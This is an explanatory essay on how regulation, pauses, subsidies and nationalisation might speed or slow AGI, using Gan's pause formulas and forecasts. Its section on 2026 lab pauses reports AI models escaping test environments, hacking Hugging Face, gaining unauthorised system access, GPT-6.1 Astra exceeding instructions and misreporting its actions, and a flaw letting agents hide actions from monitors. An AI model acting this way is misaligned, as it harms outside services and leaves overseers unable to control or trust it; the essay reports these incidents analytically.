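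Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, was frustrated by Tabarrok's post and replied that people who want regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe know it often misfires, but think the outlook is worse without it. Richard Ngo doubted that they had thought about this carefully, since he had seen very little writing on how companies might capture the rules. Kokotajlo said he had raised the problem many times and might even have called it the most likely outcome.

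He supports only some kinds of regulation. At a minimum, he would make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. At the other extreme, he would allow AGI research only in a single United Nations project, where many countries could watch the work and vote on each major training run. He most fears a "selective pause" that stops small developers and exempts the big companies at the frontier. Such a pause would greatly harm the industry and hardly delay AGI.

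Another commenter asked how leaving companies unregulated would keep governments from building military AI. Tabarrok's argument doesn't adequately explain this. Armies have their own reasons to want it, and if companies advance faster, armies can buy better models sooner. His argument is strongest when a rule moves researchers and chips from companies into military projects, or gives officials control over development that they wouldn't otherwise have.

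### Catching up after a restriction ends

Many restrictions are temporary, and a developer that keeps buying chips during a pause can work faster afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another of Gan's papers, gives a formula for how much time it recovers. If the developer pauses research in month z of the takeoff period for p months, the new finishing date T is given by

e^(γT) = e^(γT₀) + e^(γz) × (e^(γp) − 1)

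T₀ is the original finishing date and γ the growth rate of research capacity, as before. With Gan's usual numbers, a 12-month pause has these effects:

| When the pause starts | How late takeoff ends |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 5 months |
| Month 6 | 7 months |
| Month 12 | 9 months |
| Month 17 | 11.5 months |

Compute doubles twice during the pause, so the developer returns with four times as many chips and works twice as fast as when it stopped. The extra speed saves a lot of time if the developer paused early, with most of the research still to do, but little if it paused a month before the end.

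A leader that pauses alone can still finish first, even if the pause is long. In Gan's two-country model, a leader that stops for 36 months finishes in month 39.6, still ahead of the follower but almost 22 months later than it would have without the pause.

A developer can't catch up like this if its stock of chips stops growing. If compute stays flat during the 12-month pause and then grows as before, takeoff ends the full 12 months late. If it doubles once during the pause instead of twice, takeoff ends about eight months late. A research ban that scares off investors may therefore cause more delay than you'd expect from its length, because factories and data centres that nobody started building can't open when the ban ends.

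Ideas also build up during a restriction, because researchers who can't train large models can still do theory, run small experiments and read what people publish elsewhere, then test the most promising ideas when the restriction ends. But until then they can't find out which ideas work at scale, and each large experiment often depends on the results of the last one. Researchers may also leave the field. After decades without orders, the American nuclear industry had good reactor designs but had lost much of its experience in building them, and the first of two new reactors in Georgia opened about seven years late.

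The AI Futures Project worries that catch-up could be dangerous, because chips left unused under an international agreement might lead to a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. In Gan's formula, a pause never makes AGI arrive earlier, since it always adds a positive number to the right-hand side. But developers go through the later stages more quickly, which leaves less time to notice problems.

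### Later or never?

Because a pure delay only shifts the date, AGI becomes less likely to arrive at all only if something can go permanently wrong during the extra years. If the chance of that is h each year and the delay lasts d years, the eventual probability P becomes

P × (1 − h)^d

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, 66% by 2042 and 90% ever. A government then causes a two-year delay, and each year of delay carries a 1% risk of permanently preventing AGI. The delay lowers the chance of AGI by 2042 to 60%, and the risk of permanent prevention lowers it further to about 59%. The same risk lowers the chance of AGI ever arriving from 90% to about 88%.

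Even 1% a year may be too high, because very few events would prevent AGI forever. A war over Taiwan could destroy many of the world's best chip factories, but people would probably rebuild them. Permanently preventing AGI would take something like human extinction, a collapse that civilisation never recovers from, or a worldwide ban that no later government lifts. If the chance of such an event is 0.1% a year, a two-year delay lowers the probability of ever reaching AGI by only 0.2% of its value. A 50-year delay would lower it by about 5% at that rate, or about 40% at 1% a year.

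A short delay alone therefore does little for anyone who wants AGI never to arrive. They might gain more if they used the extra time to win support for a permanent ban, since that would raise h. The calculation assumes h is fixed, but politics could raise or lower it. Voters might accept a longer delay if the first one caused no visible economic harm, but they might demand an end to all restrictions if it let a rival country get ahead.

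### Regulation in AGI forecasts

Forecasters account for regulation differently, which makes their dates hard to compare. Matthew Barnett made his forecast dates later to allow for it. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023), instead multiplied ten probabilities, each of which assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. They gave a 70% chance that regulation wouldn't derail progress and arrived at a final probability of 0.4%. Without any risk from regulation, the result would have been about 0.6%, so nearly all of their scepticism came from other steps, such as making AGI cheap enough to run.

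The 30% chance of derailment in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" covers both a permanent ban and a delay that pushes AGI past 2043. A three-year delay wouldn't count as derailment if AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2033, but it would if AGI had been due in 2041. Multiplying the other probabilities by 70% roughly accounts for both cases, but a deadline of 2060 would need a new estimate.

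The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. That makes them useful for measuring the effect of a policy, but they will be too early if governments slow AI, so an actual prediction also has to account for politics.

Suppose such a forecast gives AGI a 35% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2032. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that governments cause a two-year delay, a 5% chance of a permanent worldwide ban, and a 65% chance of no effect. The chance of AGI by 2032 is then

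0.65 × 50% + 0.30 × 35% + 0.05 × 0% = 43%

The likely delay takes 4.5 percentage points off the probability of AGI by 2032, and the unlikely ban takes off 2.5. Over the long run the ban matters more, because it removes 5% of the eventual probability of AGI, while the delay removes almost none.

### What could have a lasting effect?

An intervention could make AGI less likely, rather than just delay it, if it led to a lasting limit that covered every country. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments might enforce one. They would cap the compute used in training, gather AI chips in fewer places, restrict some research and let other countries verify their compliance. To keep this possible, the paper recommends that governments start tracking chips now and keep the chip supply chain concentrated.

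A cap on compute wouldn't be enough by itself. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for training to about a quarter each year, as Amodei estimated, a model that needs ten times the permitted compute today would fit under the cap in about 20 months, and one that needs a hundred times as much would fit in a little over three years. Methods would improve more slowly if researchers had less compute for experiments, but governments would still have to keep lowering the cap or restrict the research as well.

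The countries would also have to keep trusting each other. In Gan's example of an agreement between two countries, both stop capability research but keep adding chips, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumed research would progress. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. Each side therefore needs more inspections as the pause goes on to detect cheating in time, and after about 19 months the burden of inspections outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

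Halving the cost of inspections keeps the agreement going for about 32 months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, the agreement can't begin at the original cost. Gan chose the values that the two governments place on winning and on safety, so these dates are only illustrations. But the problem arises because the stock of chips keeps growing, and a treaty that also stopped that growth would largely solve the problem.

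Even ambitious proposals usually aim for a delay. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and start again in 2040.

Public rejection might last longer than a treaty. After the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. A serious AI accident could turn voters against AI in the same way. But other countries kept building reactors, and Japan, which shut down all of its reactors after the Fukushima accident, began restarting them in 2015. Human cloning is a better example of worldwide restraint, since dozens of countries ban it and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But hardly anyone stands to make money or win a war by cloning people, so it has been much easier to give up than AGI would be.

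## Can intervention speed AI up, and can its absence slow AI down?

Governments can speed up AI progress by paying for research, chips or power, or by making it easier to build. But most current American programmes do little for frontier research because the leading developers already spend far more than the programmes offer. Weak safeguards can also slow AI down. Accidents in 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop parts of their own training, but nobody has shown that more regulation would have prevented them.

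### American programmes that help the industry

The sums in this table come from the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation:

| Programme | Date | Sum | Does it reach frontier research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for chip factories | August 2022 | $39 billion | Only through the supply of chips, years later |
| Immediate tax deduction for research done in the US | July 2025 | About $141 billion over ten years, for all industries | Yes, at profitable developers |
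| Military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | July 2025 | Up to $200 million each | Barely |
| Grant to Ai2, a nonprofit that builds open models for scientists | August 2025 | $75 million | No |

The chip grants may not add much to the world's supply of AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best ones, announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, two years before Congress passed the law. If a grant moves a factory from Taiwan to Arizona, the American chip supply is less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan, but developers have no more chips than before.

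The tax deduction reaches researchers most directly. Companies used to spread the deduction for American research over several years, starting with 10% in the first, and can now take all of it in the first year. At a tax rate of 21%, this raises the first-year tax savings of a profitable developer that spends $1 billion on American researchers from $21 million to $210 million. The developer gives up later deductions, so the main benefit is getting the money sooner. A developer that is losing money has no tax to save yet.

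The grant to Ai2 is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. Even with the $77 million Nvidia added, it would have paid for only about three days of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. Public grants might still speed up progress in the long run, since university research produced many of the ideas behind today's AI.

Faster permits could do more, because they can raise the growth rate of compute. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up approvals for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. If such measures let compute double every five months instead of six, a capability five years away would, by Gan's equation, arrive about seven months earlier. A subsidy that gave developers 10% more research compute without changing its growth rate would save less than a month. But most data centres also need local governments' approval, and developers still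 need chips and power equipment.

Overriding state AI laws would probably do very little for the frontier, since those laws cost the large developers so little.

### Would nationalising AI labs slow them?

A government could also take control of AI companies. The United States already owns about 10% of the chip maker Intel, a stake it got in August 2025 by converting grants into shares.

People who expect nationalisation to slow AI usually argue that officials make decisions slowly, that merging rival companies takes time, and that foreign researchers would leave or lose access. The last worry is realistic because the Fable 5 order covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

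The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious counterexample to the claim that government intervention slows progress. The US Army took charge in 1942 and tested a bomb less than three years later, in July 1945. However, the government had been in charge of uranium research since 1939, when a committee started with a budget of $6,000 and moved slowly. Progress sped up when the bomb became a wartime priority.

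An AI programme would share only some of the project's conditions:

| Condition | Manhattan Project | American AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Government paid for work that no company would have funded | Companies already pay |
| Organisation | Mostly new laboratories and factories | Rival companies with different software and methods |
| Foreign researchers | Refugees and British scientists had central roles | Security rules might exclude many of them |
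| Scarce supplies | Army could claim materials ahead of other users | Government could do the same with chips and power |
| Goal | A bomb that either explodes or doesn't | No agreed test for AGI |

The biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and a government takeover of AI companies is money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or around $35 billion in today's money. That is about a third of what Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost in an average year. A government that took over the companies would have to replace private investment on that scale to keep AI progressing at the same pace.

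A government could speed AI up by concentrating research in one team. Suppose it merged Gan's three equal competitors and gave the combined team all their research compute. With Gan's usual numbers, the team would finish the takeoff period about five and a half months early. If chips kept arriving during the halt, the team could stop all research for almost ten months to reorganise and still finish on the original date.

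This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that one large team uses chips as efficiently as three separate teams would. It also leaves out competition, which leads Gan's companies to put so much compute into research. A government afraid of China might feel similar pressure, but one without a serious rival might not.

A government could also take control without reorganising everything. The Army hired companies such as DuPont, which built and ran the reactors that made plutonium. A modern government could likewise set the goals and leave existing AI teams where they are. State control would probably slow AI under ordinary peacetime rules for hiring, purchasing and secrecy, but a crisis programme with plenty of money and first claim on chips could speed it up.

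### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

If Scott Alexander is right that small safety rules can prevent an accident and the harsh reaction that would follow, a lack of rules could slow AI too. The accidents of 2026 provide a partial test.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work. The table also includes pauses that these incidents didn't cause:

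| Company | What it stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the environments it uses for reinforcement learning | April | About a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the July incident | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | Longer than two weeks |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for models not yet released | After the July incidents | Several weeks |
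| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

During OpenAI's partial pause in the summer, smaller training runs continued while the company isolated its research systems from the internet and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The large run restarted on August 28, but the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

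The September pause began after a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

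A different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed OpenAI's safety tests. It sometimes went beyond its instructions and didn't accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release the model in October as planned. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Exame, 2026, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*). Customers therefore waited several weeks longer than planned for a new model, but we can't tell from the release dates how long researchers had to wait.

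Anthropic began slowing parts of its work before the summer. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its training environments in April because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left capability work to help. After the July incidents, it paused higher-risk environments, and most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31.

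On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said no accident had caused the delay, and that the company would wait longer if its safeguards weren't good enough by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

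#### How much time did the pauses cost?

The pauses probably caused short delays. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. If they had stopped all of its capability research at the start of Gan's takeoff period, the company would have finished about nine days late, as long as its supply of chips kept growing. The actual delay may have been shorter because some work continued, or longer because restarting complicated systems takes time.

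OpenAI's new monitoring could delay its research more than the pauses. Monitoring takes extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute used by the work it monitors. If the company monitored everything its researchers ran, they would have about 17% less compute for research, which would delay the end of Gan's period by about a month. The actual delay should be shorter, since OpenAI described monitoring mainly for work in which its most capable models use tools.

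Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. If each model made research 20% faster than the last, using the old one for another two weeks would delay research by a little over two days per generation.

### Would regulation have prevented the pauses?

The companies chose these pauses. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The pauses show that accidents can interrupt research, but not that regulation would have prevented the accidents.

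California's SB 53 was already in force when the accidents happened, but it doesn't tell developers how to isolate a test environment. A more specific rule might have helped. For example, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one barrier, and a government could have required several independent barriers between a dangerous model and the internet.

But regulators would have needed to see the problem in advance, and they could easily have missed it. Anthropic spent the spring improving its security and still overlooked tests run by outside organisations, which is where its July incidents happened.

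Alexander's argument can hold even if a rule works only some of the time. A rule that slowed research by 1% would set a developer back less than four days a year, while OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If those pauses stopped all research, such a rule would have had to prevent about 15% of the lost time to make up for the delay it caused. If they stopped only half the research, it would have had to prevent about 29%. We don't know whether any current rule prevents that much.

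A rule might also just make a company pay for safeguards sooner. OpenAI would have had to pay for better isolation and monitoring whether it installed them before or after the accident. Installing them earlier would have sped up research overall only if it avoided enough disruption.

Some proposed laws would slow AI on purpose. Amodei thinks voluntary steps aren't enough and wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors, but his company adopted a wait of 14 days. A law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days would probably cause more delay than the company's own rule.

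### Was there a backlash?

Alexander suggested that even a fairly small accident might cause a panic, such as a faulty AI inserting malicious code and bringing down a few websites. The break-in at Hugging Face was arguably more serious, yet the federal government didn't crack down. After OpenAI paused training in September, Trump said that the United States wasn't going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A few days later, the White House and six companies signed their voluntary accord.

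The 18-day ban on Fable 5 in June looks more like the overreaction Alexander feared, but no accident prompted it, and the government soon backed down.

A stronger reaction could still come. Drug companies began withdrawing thalidomide in late 1961, and Congress passed a stricter drug law almost a year later. The Democrats who won Congress in November 2026 may yet pass stricter rules. An accident that killed people might cause a very different reaction from one that exposed computer systems. So far, the accidents have slowed AI mainly through the companies' own decisions.

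### Does oversight make progress more durable?

Abiri argues that well-designed oversight supports technical progress by replacing uncertainty with clear rules, so that companies can plan ahead and investors know what they are paying for. He cites IBM's report that common standards for recording where data came from reduced the company's data clearance time by 58% for outside data and 62% for internal data.

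IBM's figures are at least about AI, but IBM was reporting on its own programme. They also measure only one administrative task, clearing data, and a developer could do that faster without producing a better model any sooner.

Much of Abiri's other evidence comes from finance, environmental rules and medicine. For example, Britain's regulatory sandbox cut authorisation times for financial companies by 40%. Those companies can't legally operate without authorisation, so a quicker process helps them. American AI developers don't need a regulator to approve a model's safety before they train it, so they have no such wait for a sandbox to shorten.

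Abiri also presents a survey about digital assets as early evidence about AI regulation. In it, 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of that market's growth. Cryptocurrency investors may want reassurance that their assets are legal, but investors in frontier AI have supplied enormous sums without much regulatory clarity.

China provides a closer comparison. Its regulators delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months for a security assessment, but most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, according to Abiri. This supports his view that regulators can learn to work faster. However, these reviews controlled when the public could use a model, so even the six-month delay didn't necessarily slow research.

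Abiri accepts that badly designed rules cause harm. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. That's reasonable, but it makes his theory hard to test, because anyone can blame a rule's failure on bad design. To make it testable, he would need to say in advance which AI rules should speed up research.

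The best evidence for his view may come from OpenAI's systems. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses that OpenAI later said it had fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Finding such a weakness before an accident could plausibly save a developer from another pause. No government required the review, and nobody has measured whether it saved more research time than it took.
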